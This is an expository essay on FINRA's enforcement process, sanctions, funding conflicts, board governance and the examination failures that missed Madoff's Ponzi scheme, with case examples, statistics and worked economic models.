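If a case doesn't settle, the enforcement lawyers file a complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs a panel of three. The chief hearing officer picks the other two from the industry, mostly from current and former members of FINRA's committees, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. Industry panelists can recognize an implausible excuse about trading practices, but they may also sympathize with a colleague or want to punish a competitor.

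The case of John Saad, a regional director at a broker-dealer in Atlanta, went through every stage. In 2006 he cancelled a business trip to Memphis, stayed at a hotel in Atlanta instead, and used forged receipts to claim the cost of the trip. His false expense claims came to about $1,144. He also misled FINRA's investigators. No customer lost money, but the hearing panel barred him from the industry.

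Saad appealed to the NAC, which upheld the bar in 2009. The NAC has 15 members, and a majority must come from outside the industry. It can reduce or increase a penalty, and FINRA's board can call a case for its own review. The SEC upheld the bar in 2010. Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which accepts the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

In *Saad v. SEC* (2013), the court sent the case back to the SEC because it had not considered some possible mitigating factors, including that Saad's employer had fired him before FINRA knew of his misconduct. FINRA and the SEC reconsidered and kept the bar. In 2017 the court sent the case back again so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court decision on when a sanction counts as a penalty. The SEC again upheld the bar, and the court agreed in November 2020, fourteen years after the false claims.

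Permanent exclusion is a harsh punishment for stealing $1,144. The SEC reasoned that someone who forges records and lies to investigators might also be dishonest with customers' money. That concern is serious because examiners depend on firms' records, but it is debatable whether it justifies a lifetime ban for a first offense.

The Exchange Act leaves a penalty in force during an SEC appeal, but FINRA's own rules put fines and temporary suspensions on hold until the SEC decides. Bars and expulsions take effect immediately, though the constitutionality of immediate expulsion is now disputed. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) describes the case of a penny-stock firm that bought a generic list of money-laundering warning signs from a vendor and never adapted it to its risky business. The case number dates from 2012, yet the penalties against the firm and one of its employees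 were still on hold pending review. Another employee was already serving a six-month suspension.

### Setting the penalty

The hearing panels and the NAC use FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines*, which the NAC has revised periodically since 1993. For each type of violation, the guidelines give a range of fines and may suggest a suspension, a bar or expulsion. The ranges are not mandatory. In 2022 the NAC introduced separate ranges for individuals and for firms of different sizes. The lowest recommended fine for any firm is $5,000, according to Mondaq. The revision also removed the upper limit on fines against midsize and large firms for many of the most serious violations. That limit had been $310,000, according to The DI Wire's *FINRA’s National Adjudicatory Council Revises Sanction Guidelines*.

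Suppose a small firm overcharged its customers by $60,000 in total because no supervisor checked its prices, and the recommended fine is $5,000 to $50,000. (The facts and the upper limit are invented.) A panel might calculate the penalty as follows:

1. It orders restitution of $60,000, since the customers' losses are easy to measure.
2. It takes $27,500, the middle of the range, as a starting point for the fine. The guidelines have no formula, so another panel might start elsewhere.
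3. It raises the fine to $40,000 because FINRA had warned the firm about its prices two years earlier.
4. It lowers the fine to $30,000 because the firm corrected its prices before examiners arrived.

The firm pays $90,000, not counting interest. If it had already faced discipline for overcharging, the panel could go above the range or expel the firm, because the guidelines call for harsher penalties for repeat offenders. The panel could also suspend the supervisor.

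FINRA uses the whole range of penalties. It has fined UBS Financial Services $20 million for violating anti-money-laundering rules, and has expelled a much smaller firm, Reid & Rudiger, and barred its cofounders (FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*). Expelling a large firm would be harder because its customers would have to move their accounts.

### Robinhood

In June 2021 Robinhood Financial, whose trading app had attracted millions of inexperienced investors, settled the largest case FINRA had ever brought. The firm agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

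FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers false information about how much cash they had and whether they were trading with borrowed money. The firm used computer programs, with little human supervision, to decide who could trade options, and some customers under 21 were approved after claiming more than three years of experience with options. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, the firm's systems failed and customers could not trade. Robinhood also did not report tens of thousands of written complaints to FINRA.

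The fine was about 6 percent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue of $959 million, and the company went public a month later. FINRA could have demanded more, but Robinhood might then have contested the charges, and its customers might have waited years for their money.

In March 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood Financial and an affiliate another $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution. It found that they had missed signs of suspicious activity, opened thousands of accounts without properly verifying customers' identities, and failed to supervise the technology that processed trades. Some customers had also received worse prices because Robinhood changed the terms of their orders, a practice it had not adequately explained. Some of the failures dated from before the 2021 settlement, so the second case does not necessarily show that the first fine did not work.

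### Penalties since 2021

| Year | Fines and disgorgement ($ millions) | Restitution ($ millions) | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 269 | 386 | 1 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 227 | 328 | 7 |
| 2023 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 178 | 257 | 5 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 182 | 354 | 4 |
| 2025 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 187 | 235 | 1 |

Disgorgement is the repayment of illegal profits. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from FINRA's published key statistics, and those for 2025 from its annual report. The two sources may count fines differently. The annual report implies a 2024 total of about $66 million, compared with $75.6 million in the key statistics, so the 2025 figure may be somewhat low relative to earlier years.

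A single case can distort a year's total fines. Fines against Robinhood made up more than half of the 2021 total and a third of the 2025 total. The number of people barred each year is steadier, but bars are rare. FINRA barred 187 people in 2025, about three for every 10,000 registered representatives. It expelled 18 firms in five years.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's estimate of $154 million in FINRA fines, restitution and disgorgement for 2025, up 77 percent from 2024. FINRA's own figures for 2025 add up to about $95 million. The law firm's totals for fines and restitution are close to FINRA's, so most of the gap probably comes from how the law firm counted disgorgement.

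Some small firms complain that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* cites a count of 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024. But nearly nine in ten members are small, so they would face many cases even if FINRA treated all firms alike. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* responds to the charge that FINRA has to meet a quota by stating that it sets no minimum target for fines and does not tie pay to them.

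Lawyers who represent investors complain instead that FINRA is too lenient. At a House hearing, a representative of their bar association, PIABA, accused FINRA of "securities industry appeasement," according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. But the falling number of cases may not be due to leniency. Brian Rubin, a defense lawyer, suggests in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* that cases fell because there are fewer brokerage firms and because customers complain less when markets are rising.

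### Does the expected penalty exceed the gain?

The standard economic theory of deterrence compares what an offender expects to lose with what he expects to gain. If *p* is the probability that FINRA detects and punishes a violation, *S* is the total cost of the sanction and *G* is the gain, then a firm that cares only about money will obey the rule when

*p* × *S* > *G*.

The small firm gained $60,000 by overcharging its customers and would pay $90,000 if FINRA punished it, so the penalty deters the firm only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. If FINRA caught one such firm in five, the sanction would have to exceed $300,000 to deter it. Restitution would make up $60,000 of that, so the fine would have to exceed $240,000, nearly five times the top of the assumed range.

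Nobody knows *p*, because undetected violations do not appear in any statistics. Besides FINRA's penalties, a firm that gets caught has to pay its lawyers, and it may lose customers and face private claims. But restitution alone can never deter a firm like this one unless detection is certain, because it only returns what the firm took. The fine has to be large enough to make up for the violations FINRA misses.

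A bar can cost a broker much more than a fine. A barred person may not work for any FINRA member in any capacity. Suppose a broker earns $150,000 a year and could earn $90,000 in another line of work. If he is 20 years from retirement, losing that extra $60,000 a year costs him about $750,000 in today's money, at a discount rate of 5 percent. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $75,000. If he planned to retire in two years, the expected cost would be about $11,000.

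A barred broker may still try to move into insurance or investment advice, because FINRA has no authority over insurance agents or over investment advisers who are not also brokers. State regulators can stop some of these moves. Frantz Ward's *Beware of the Potential Effect of FINRA Sanctions* warns that a FINRA sanction can also affect a salesperson's state license.

The best-known evidence on what happens to offenders comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019). The paper uses FINRA's public BrokerCheck records to follow about 1.2 million people registered as brokers between 2005 and 2015, and compares the careers of those with and without a new misconduct record. It defines misconduct broadly to include customer settlements and awards, regulatory penalties, dismissals after allegations and some criminal cases.

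About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one incident. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Nearly half of offenders left their firm within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of the offenders who left found another industry job within a year, not far below the 52 percent for other advisers who left. The firms that hired them tended to employ more people with past misconduct and to pay less.

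Employers therefore punish misconduct, but other employers partly undo the punishment. This lowers *S* for a broker whom FINRA does not bar. The study does not measure how many people obeyed the rules for fear of a penalty, and it cannot count misconduct that nobody reported. Some customer settlements may involve innocent brokers whose firms paid to avoid a costly dispute. Still, the high rate of repeat offenses suggests that ordinary penalties fail to deter a small group of brokers, for whom longer suspensions or more bars would make sense.

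### Unpaid fines

FINRA's totals count the fines it imposed, including some it cannot collect. It can suspend or expel a member that does not pay, but it cannot use this threat against someone it has already excluded. NASD once fined the firm Fiero Brothers and its owner $1 million, expelled the firm and barred the owner. When they did not pay, the regulator sued. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given FINRA the power to collect its fines through the courts.

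FINRA often does not fine a person it bars, or makes the fine payable only if the person returns to the industry. This avoids costly attempts to collect from people who may have no money. It also means that a broker who is ready to leave the business can sometimes keep money he would otherwise have paid in fines, unless customers or the government sue.

### Firms with many past violations

Since January 2022, FINRA has had a rule, Rule 4111, for firms that repeatedly hire people with bad records or break the rules themselves. Each year, FINRA calculates several scores for every member, covering past penalties and customer awards, pending cases, dismissals after allegations, and the number of brokers who came from expelled firms. It adjusts the scores for the number of brokers, so a 20-broker firm with eight past events on its brokers' records has 0.4 events per broker. It then compares the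 adjusted scores with thresholds for firms of similar size.

FINRA's staff then check whether a high-scoring firm really poses a risk. A firm that qualifies for the first time gets one chance to lower its scores by dismissing brokers. If its scores remain too high, FINRA can make it deposit cash or securities in an account it cannot withdraw from without permission, or restrict its business in other ways. The deposit gives the firm a reason to improve and may help pay customers who win claims against it. The firm can challenge FINRA's decision before a hearing officer.

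Smaller firms objected that the formula could penalize them for unproven allegations. FINRA replied that the thresholds would flag only firms with far more incidents than their peers, and that its staff would review each case before imposing anything. Investors' lawyers wanted a national fund to pay customers when their brokers could not, because deposits from a few high-risk firms would leave many awards unpaid. FINRA treated the fund as a separate question.

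The rule makes it more expensive to hire a broker with a bad record, which addresses a problem that Egan, Matvos and Seru identified. But a dismissed broker can join another firm that is still below the thresholds, so some of the risk may move there. The study's data end six years before the rule took effect, so they cannot show whether it has reduced misconduct.

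## Conflicts of interest when the industry pays for and helps run its regulator

The securities industry can influence an SRO by paying it fees, holding seats on its board, offering jobs to its staff, and owning it or doing business with it. The best-documented failures happened at exchanges that policed their own owners or customers. FINRA does not own a market, but its members supply most of its income and ten of its 23 governors.

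### Who pays FINRA

FINRA's audited 2025 accounts, which include its subsidiaries, list the following income. They exclude money that FINRA collects on behalf of others, such as the SEC's transaction fee.

| Source | 2025 ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from members, after $150 million in rebates | 990.9 |
| User fees, such as those for registration, exams and arbitration | 386.5 |
| Contract services, including running the CAT and policing exchanges | 285.6 |
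| Investment gains | 139.2 |
| Interest and dividends | 83.0 |
| Fines, including disgorgement | 77.6 |

FINRA collects most of its regulatory fees through three charges on member firms. The Gross Income Assessment depends on a firm's revenue, the Personnel Assessment on how many brokers it registers, and the Trading Activity Fee on how much it trades. Together they are meant to reflect the cost of regulating a firm, although FINRA does not try to calculate that cost for each firm.

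Suppose the annuity seller with 200 brokers has revenue of $60 million. Under FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, it owes $1,200 on its first $1 million in 2026, 0.1827 percent of the next $24 million, 0.3909 percent of the next $25 million and 0.0779 percent of the last $10 million. That comes to about $150,600, ignoring a three-year averaging rule for firms with revenue above $25 million. Its Personnel Assessment totals $45,300, at a rate per broker of $245 for the first five, $235 for the next 20 and $225 for the rest. The two charges together come to about $196,000, or about a third of one percent of its revenue.

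A single firm has little influence over FINRA, because it cannot stay in business without FINRA membership. The industry as a whole has more, since members can lobby for lower fees and their representatives vote on the budget. FINRA also earns more when its members do. Members' combined revenue rose from $398.5 billion in 2021 to $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. FINRA's receipts from its Gross Income Assessment rose from $198.4 million to $524.6 million over the same period, partly because it had raised the assessment's rates. A regulator funded this way has some reason to welcome growth in trading, including trading that may not be good for customers.

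### Higher fees, rebates and a smaller budget

In November 2024 FINRA filed a plan to raise many of its fees in stages. Nicholson's *FINRA Seeks to Raise Financial Member Fees in 2025* put the increase at about $450 million a year by 2029. The annuity seller's two assessments would rise from about $181,000 in 2025 to $243,000 in 2029 if its size stayed the same.

FINRA said that its technology costs had grown by about 11 percent a year for five years and that the SEC had given it more rules to enforce. It expected to draw about $100 million from its reserves in 2024, and projected that without higher fees the reserves would fall below a year's operating costs by 2027 (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2024). FINRA's board, including its industry governors, unanimously approved the plan to raise fees (FINRA, 2024). The vote is some evidence that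 industry governors don't simply underfund their regulator.

The forecast was too pessimistic, because trading and industry revenue rose, as did the value of FINRA's investments. FINRA made $99.6 million in 2024 and $252.8 million in 2025, and its reserves reached $2.3 billion. The reserves came originally from the sale of Nasdaq, and FINRA aims to keep at least one year's spending in reserve. It returned $50 million to members in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

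FINRA cut its operating budget for 2026 but still expects to add $165 million to its reserves that year, so a shortage of money does not explain the cuts. FINRA attributes them to a more efficient organization. A skeptic could point out that members are getting both rebates and narrower examinations, as one would expect if they had too much influence. FINRA's accounts are consistent with both explanations.

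### Who benefits from fines

FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to punish too much rather than too little. Its financial principles try to remove the temptation. The operating budget assumes that there will be no fines, and the board or its finance committee must separately approve any use of the money. They can spend it on four things:

- one-time projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
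- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low

In 2025 FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, not counting $3.4 million in disgorgement that goes to its investor education foundation. It had $84.9 million in expenses that fines could be used for, and covered the difference from other funds. The largest group of projects was for examinations, investigations and discipline, including $10.4 million for examiners' software. Another $8.8 million paid for staff training.

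These limits stop FINRA from depending on fines for its payroll, but FINRA still benefits from fines. If it would have bought the software anyway, each dollar of fines spent on it leaves FINRA another dollar to spend elsewhere or return to members. The operating budget assumes no fines, but according to the SEC's 2024 notice, FINRA's longer-term cash projections include a conservative amount. Still, the incentive to over-punish is probably weak, because fines made up less than 5 percent of FINRA's net revenue in 2025, before investment income.

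### The board

On June 30, 2026, FINRA's board had 12 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, Robert Cook. Its chair, Scott Curtis, came from the brokerage firm Raymond James. The other industry governors included executives of J.P. Morgan, Merrill and Robinhood. FINRA had fined Robinhood twice in the previous five years.

As in 2007, member firms elect seven of the industry governors by size class. The board appoints the other three to represent particular kinds of business, such as brokers affiliated with insurers or mutual funds. The 2,832 small firms elect three governors. The large firms also elect three, though there were only 141 of them in late 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Raise Fees Starting in 2025* (2024). Each small-firm governor therefore represents more than 900 firms, compared with about 47 for each large-firm governor. Large firms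 each employ many more brokers, however, so giving every firm's vote equal weight would not obviously be fairer.

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Public governors can't have material business relationships with the industry, and anyone who worked for a broker-dealer within the past year counts as industry. After that year, a retired broker can qualify as public. In 2026 the public governors included former executives of Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. Another, Heather Traeger, came from a Texas teachers' pension fund, but none had a listed affiliation with a group representing small investors. Former insiders know what to ask management, but they may also share the industry's assumptions.

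The board sets FINRA's budget and approves its rule proposals, but FINRA's staff decide whom to charge. Only public governors sit on the committee that reviews executive pay. An industry governor can therefore more easily weaken a rule or program than protect a particular firm.

### Staff who may want a job in the industry

An examiner who hopes to work for a brokerage firm might go easy on it. But she might instead be strict, because firms want to hire people who know the rules and have shown they can build a case. FINRA compares its pay mainly with that of financial companies, because they recruit from each other. Cook received a salary of $1.1 million and a bonus of $2.51 million in 2026. Competitive pay helps FINRA keep staff, but it gives critics another reason to see FINRA as part of Wall Street.

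Most of the best research on this "revolving door" concerns government staff. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on civil cases about misleading accounts. The study measured how aggressively the lawyers pursued each case, using indicators such as the damages collected and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been more aggressive, which fits the idea that they were demonstrating their skill. The study also found some signs of leniency among a subset of the lawyers.

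*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense, possibly because banks then had a greater need for people who understood the rules. If regulators were mainly trading leniency for jobs, more would probably leave when enforcement was lax.

Other studies have found favoritism. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left credit rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, they gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did. Rating agencies, like FINRA, are private and funded by fees from the companies they judge.

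The differences may depend on how visible the work is. An SEC lawyer's court case is public, so a future employer can see how well she did, whereas a patent examiner or rating analyst makes many small judgments that outsiders find hard to check. If so, FINRA's trial lawyers probably have more to gain from being tough than its examiners do, because examination reports are confidential and an examiner can drop a finding without anyone outside FINRA knowing. This is only an inference from other organizations, and a study of FINRA's own examiners would be better evidence.

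### Exchanges that police their owners and customers

After NASD failed to act against Nasdaq dealers in the early 1990s, a similar failure occurred at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange assigned each stock to a "specialist," a firm that ran the auction in that stock and could also trade for itself. The specialist was supposed to match customers' buy and sell orders when their prices were compatible. If one customer offered to sell 1,000 shares at $20.00 and another was willing to pay $20.05, a dishonest specialist could buy the shares at $20.00 and resell them at $20.05, taking $50 that should have gone to the customers. Specialists could also trade ahead of a customer's order.

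In 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges by the SEC and the Exchange. A 2005 SEC order against the Exchange itself found that improper trading by specialists from 1999 to 2003 had cost customers more than $158 million and that the Exchange had failed to police it properly. The SEC censured the Exchange and required it to pay for regular outside audits of its regulatory work. At the time, the Exchange belonged to its members, including the specialist firms.

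The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) had a similar problem with a customer, the brokerage firm optionsXpress. The SEC was investigating whether the firm had broken rules that require short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, to deliver the shares on time. In a 2013 order, the SEC found that CBOE had failed to enforce these rules and that its staff did not understand them well enough to investigate. CBOE had also helped the firm with its written response to the SEC's investigators. CBOE and an affiliate agreed to pay $6 million, the first fine the SEC had imposed on an exchange for failures in its regulatory oversight.

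CBOE converted from member to shareholder ownership in 2010, during the period the SEC examined, so the case does not show which kind of owner is worse. Some economic models predict that shareholder-owned exchanges will enforce investor protection rules more strictly than member-owned ones in many circumstances. A Cato Institute essay argues that an exchange's desire to attract trading volume protects investors best, whoever owns the exchange. But few customers could have noticed that a specialist had stepped between them and another trader, so they had no reason to move their orders.

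### Why an SRO may enforce too little

Some of these failures may be due to incompetence, but even a competent SRO might choose weak enforcement. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why with an economic model in which brokers can cheat their customers. The SRO, which aims to make its members as well off as possible, first chooses how often to investigate and how to punish fraud. Brokers then compete by offering contracts to customers, who choose the best one.

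DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that an SRO will investigate brokers less often than customers would like, because weak enforcement raises brokers' profits. When a customer cannot see what his broker is doing, an investigation may catch the broker cheating, or the contract may pay the broker enough for honest results that cheating is not worth the risk. If the SRO investigates less, customers have to pay brokers more to keep them honest. Even fierce competition does not eliminate this extra pay, because a customer who pays less will expect to be cheated.

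This simplified version of the model uses invented numbers. A customer's investment has an even chance of gaining $100 or nothing, and only the broker sees the result. If it gains $100, he can report no gain and keep the money. If the SRO investigates a report of no gain, it always discovers the truth, and a broker who lied has to return the $100. He has no other wealth, so the SRO can't take more than that.

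Let *q* be the share of such reports that the SRO investigates. A broker who steals the gain keeps an average of $100 × (1 − *q*), so the customer must promise him at least that much as a bonus for honestly reporting a gain. There is a gain half the time, so the average bonus is $50 × (1 − *q*). The other half of the time, the broker honestly reports no gain, and the SRO may investigate. Each investigation costs $20, so the fees customers pay for investigations average $10 × *q*. The customer's average return is $50 minus the average bonus and fees, or $40 × *q*.

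Customers would like the SRO to investigate every report, which would leave them with $40. The brokers would then earn no bonus, so their SRO prefers to investigate as few reports as possible. If customers could earn $12 on average by putting their money elsewhere, the SRO has to leave them at least that much, so it investigates 30 percent of the reports.

Now suppose the government threatens to take over. It would investigate every report, but less efficiently, at $40 each. This would cost an average of $20 per customer and leave customers with $30. If the government will step in whenever the SRO leaves customers with less than $30, the SRO has to raise *q* to 75 percent.

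| Who chooses | Reports investigated | Average left for customer | Average bonus for broker | Average cost of investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO, with no threat | 30% | $12.00 | $35.00 | $3.00 |
| SRO, under threat | 75% | $30.00 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
| Customers | 100% | $40.00 | $0 | $10.00 |

In both the paper and this example, the SRO does just enough to prevent a government takeover, so the government never has to investigate anyone. Douglas hoped his shotgun behind the door would work this way. But the threat works only if the government can investigate at a tolerable cost. If its investigations cost $80 each, a takeover would leave customers with only $10, less than they could earn elsewhere, so the SRO could ignore the threat and go back to investigating 30 percent.

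In laboratory experiments, people who played these roles for money behaved much as the model predicts. But the model fits the NASD of the early 1990s, when dealers ran the important committees, better than it fits FINRA, where public governors hold a majority. It also treats members as identical, though an honest firm may want the SRO to catch rivals who damage the industry's reputation. And the SEC can put pressure on FINRA without replacing it, by rewriting its rules or removing its executives.

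More investigation by an SRO is not always better for customers, either. A later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), models a market where customers can also discipline brokers by leaving those who get poor results. This sometimes punishes honest brokers who were unlucky. Brokers may therefore set up an SRO to investigate more precisely, so that customers rely less on reputation. This benefits the brokers but can leave customers worse off.

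### Complaints that FINRA is too strict

Small firms have long complained that large ones use the rules against them. Compliance has fixed costs because a firm with five brokers needs written procedures and annual tests, just as a firm with 5,000 does. FINRA's fees also take a larger share of revenue from some smaller firms. At 2026 rates, the Gross Income Assessment is about 0.29 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 million and 0.06 percent for one with $5 billion. Large firms might therefore support an expensive rule because it would hurt their smaller competitors more.

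The number of member firms has fallen by more than a third since the 2007 merger vote, which is consistent with this complaint. But mergers between firms and falling commissions would also reduce the number of small firms. The recent fee increase fits the complaint less well, since The Wealth Advisor reported a median annual increase of 3.9 percent for small firms and 5.4 percent for large ones.

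In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator. She says its members do not control it, so it does not answer to the industry, and it lacks the public accountability of a government agency. Such a body could easily regulate too much, since it bears little of the cost of its own rules. By contrast, the *Letter Opposing Legislative Proposal to Create a Self-Regulatory Organization for Investment Advisers*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, warns that industry money and board seats may make an SRO easier to capture than a government agency.

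Both could be right about different rules. A board strongly influenced by large firms might approve paperwork that burdens small firms and still be slow to restrict a product that large firms sell. Checking for this would require looking at which firms gain and lose from each rule, because counting FINRA's rules or fines would not reveal it.

Defenders of SROs reply that industry can capture a government agency too. Congress sets the SEC's budget, and companies can lobby Congress. In 2000 the SEC proposed restricting the consulting work that accounting firms did for companies they audited. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, later wrote that members of Congress had threatened the SEC's funding over the proposal, and the SEC adopted a weaker rule. A 2016 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that membership fees give a regulator steadier funding than a legislature does. The CFA Institute's *Self-Regulation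 in Securities Markets* acknowledges the conflicts but still supports having an SRO as the front-line regulator because the SEC's budget is too small to cover everything.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks public funding would remove the industry's influence. It is a weaker defense of industry board seats, because Congress could let a regulator charge fees without giving the firms that pay them a vote. The case for those seats has to rest on the governors' expertise. FINRA could get some of that expertise from the advisory committees it already has, though member firms might cooperate less with a regulator they had no part in running.

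## How examiners missed the Madoff and Stanford frauds

Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford each owned a FINRA member firm and ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. FINRA and the SEC inspected both firms for years. Madoff's fraud ended only when he confessed in December 2008, and the SEC shut down Stanford's two months later.

FINRA's board asked a committee of four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong, and FINRA (2009) published their report that fall. The SEC Office of Inspector General covered the SEC's failures in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) and, on Stanford, *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (2010). For the Madoff report, the inspector general searched 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. The FINRA committee's evidence was narrower because its lawyers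 interviewed only current FINRA staff. FINRA was still called NASD at the time of most of the examinations.

### Madoff's hidden business

Madoff's New York firm ran a real and respected market-making business. He also managed money for investors, claiming to earn steady returns from large-company stocks while limiting losses with options. According to the SEC, he never made any trades for these clients. He kept their money in a bank account, paid withdrawals from it and sent them invented statements. FINRA's committee put investors' losses at about $64 billion, including profits that existed only on the statements.

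Madoff's brokerage and advisory businesses came under different laws. FINRA has no authority to enforce the Investment Advisers Act, which governs people paid to manage other people's investments. Madoff told FINRA that he had no customers. He kept the brokerage's money at the Bank of New York and his clients' money at JP Morgan Chase, and gave examiners only the Bank of New York statements. In 2007 he showed an examiner around the 18th and 19th floors of his building, but not the 17th, which housed the advisory business.

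The table includes an examination of Cohmad Securities, a small broker-dealer that Madoff partly owned and that brought him investors.

| Date | What the inspectors had | Check that could have exposed the fraud | Why they did not complete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | SEC: evidence that a suspected Ponzi scheme placed all its money with Madoff | Get his share records from the clearing agency | They got the records from Madoff and concentrated on his associate |
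| 2003, 2005 | FINRA: records of the brokerage business only | Test his claim to have no customers against outside sources | FINRA's procedures relied on the firm's answers |
| 2004 | SEC, Washington: a hedge fund manager's complaint | Ask FINRA for trading data | They drafted the letter but thought the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 | SEC, New York: emails in which an investor's staff doubted his trading | Pursue a financial institution's reply that his account showed no trades | An assistant director thought the reply needed no follow-up |
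| 2006 | FINRA, at Cohmad: large, regular payments from Madoff | Ask for the records behind the payments | The lead examiner recalled that his manager told him not to review them |
| 2006 | SEC enforcement: a complaint with about 30 warning signs | Pursue FINRA's report that he held no options on a given date | They doubted the complaint and focused on whether he should register as an adviser |
| 2007 | FINRA: $8 million of new "commissions" and a large check to Cohmad | Trace the payments and read his adviser registration | Procedures required neither step |

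More frequent visits would probably not have helped. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists a regular examination at least every other year for two decades, plus a separate trading examination every year from 1997.

The 2007 examination took 78.5 hours. The examiner, whom his superiors considered thorough, found that the firm had understated its $543 million of capital by $7,201.68. He checked assets on the firm's books against outside documents such as bank statements. This method works well for catching a firm that claims money it does not have, but Madoff was hiding an account that he had left off the books.

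### What FINRA could still have pursued

FINRA's committee identified three leads that examiners could have followed without new powers. Cohmad said Madoff's payments were fees for executing trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Such fees should vary with trading, but in each of eight months of 2005 the payment was $581,150.17. Cohmad later admitted that Madoff was paying it for bringing in clients. The examiners at Madoff's firm did not know that he owned part of Cohmad. FINRA assigned New York firms to its examiners alphabetically, so one group had Madoff's firm, listed under B for Bernard, and another had Cohmad.

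The "commissions" in the 2007 examination were client money that Madoff had moved from JP Morgan Chase through his London affiliate and into the brokerage. This new income made up 23 percent of the firm's revenue for the quarter, just below the 25 percent at which FINRA's software would have flagged it. The examiner asked about it and accepted an oral explanation.

The best lead was a public form. When Madoff registered with the SEC as an investment adviser in September 2006, he reported 23 clients and $17 billion in assets, which he said his own firm held. This contradicted what he had told FINRA, that he had no customers and held no customer assets. FINRA ran the registration database for the SEC under contract, but most FINRA examiners could not access it. They could still have read the form on the SEC's website.

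The committee concluded that FINRA was fundamentally hampered by its lack of jurisdiction over investment advisers, and advised it to ask Congress for that authority. But Madoff ran his brokerage and advisory businesses inside one company, and the committee also said FINRA could demand information about securities trades anywhere in a member firm, including its advisory business. The jurisdiction gap helps explain why examiners were not trained to look there, but they could still have asked Madoff where his clients' $17 billion was.

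### Confirming trades with a third party

The Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing agency, keeps electronic records of the shares that brokers hold. An examiner can add up the shares on a firm's client statements and ask DTC how many the firm has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the statements show 3 million Microsoft shares and DTC's records show 40,000. The firm then has to say who holds the other 2,960,000, and the examiner can ask that institution too.

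In *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations*, consultants to the SEC Office of Inspector General compared the statements of one fund that had invested with Madoff against clearing records for four trading days in March 2005. They also checked six Nasdaq stocks in OATS, NASD's order database. They concluded that the comparison would have raised a serious red flag and that further inquiry would probably have uncovered the scheme. FINRA therefore already had data that could have exposed Madoff but had never seen a client's statement. The SEC could have obtained statements from the funds that invested with him but never compared them with independent trading data.

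Madoff knew the SEC could easily check his trades with his DTC account number. When he gave the SEC the number in 2006, he thought "it was the end, game over," according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*, but nobody there used it.

The test works only if the evidence comes directly from the third party. In 1992, SEC examiners got their DTC records from Madoff, who could have altered them. The third party must also be independent. The SEC alleged that Madoff's auditor depended on him financially and did no meaningful audits. FINRA checked only that the auditor had a license and was legally separate from the firm.

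Examiners also need to know which claim to test. If FINRA had asked the Bank of New York to confirm the brokerage's balances in 2007, the bank would have truthfully confirmed them. To find the other account, examiners would have had to compare what Madoff told FINRA with what he told his clients or the SEC.

### Stanford's certificates of deposit

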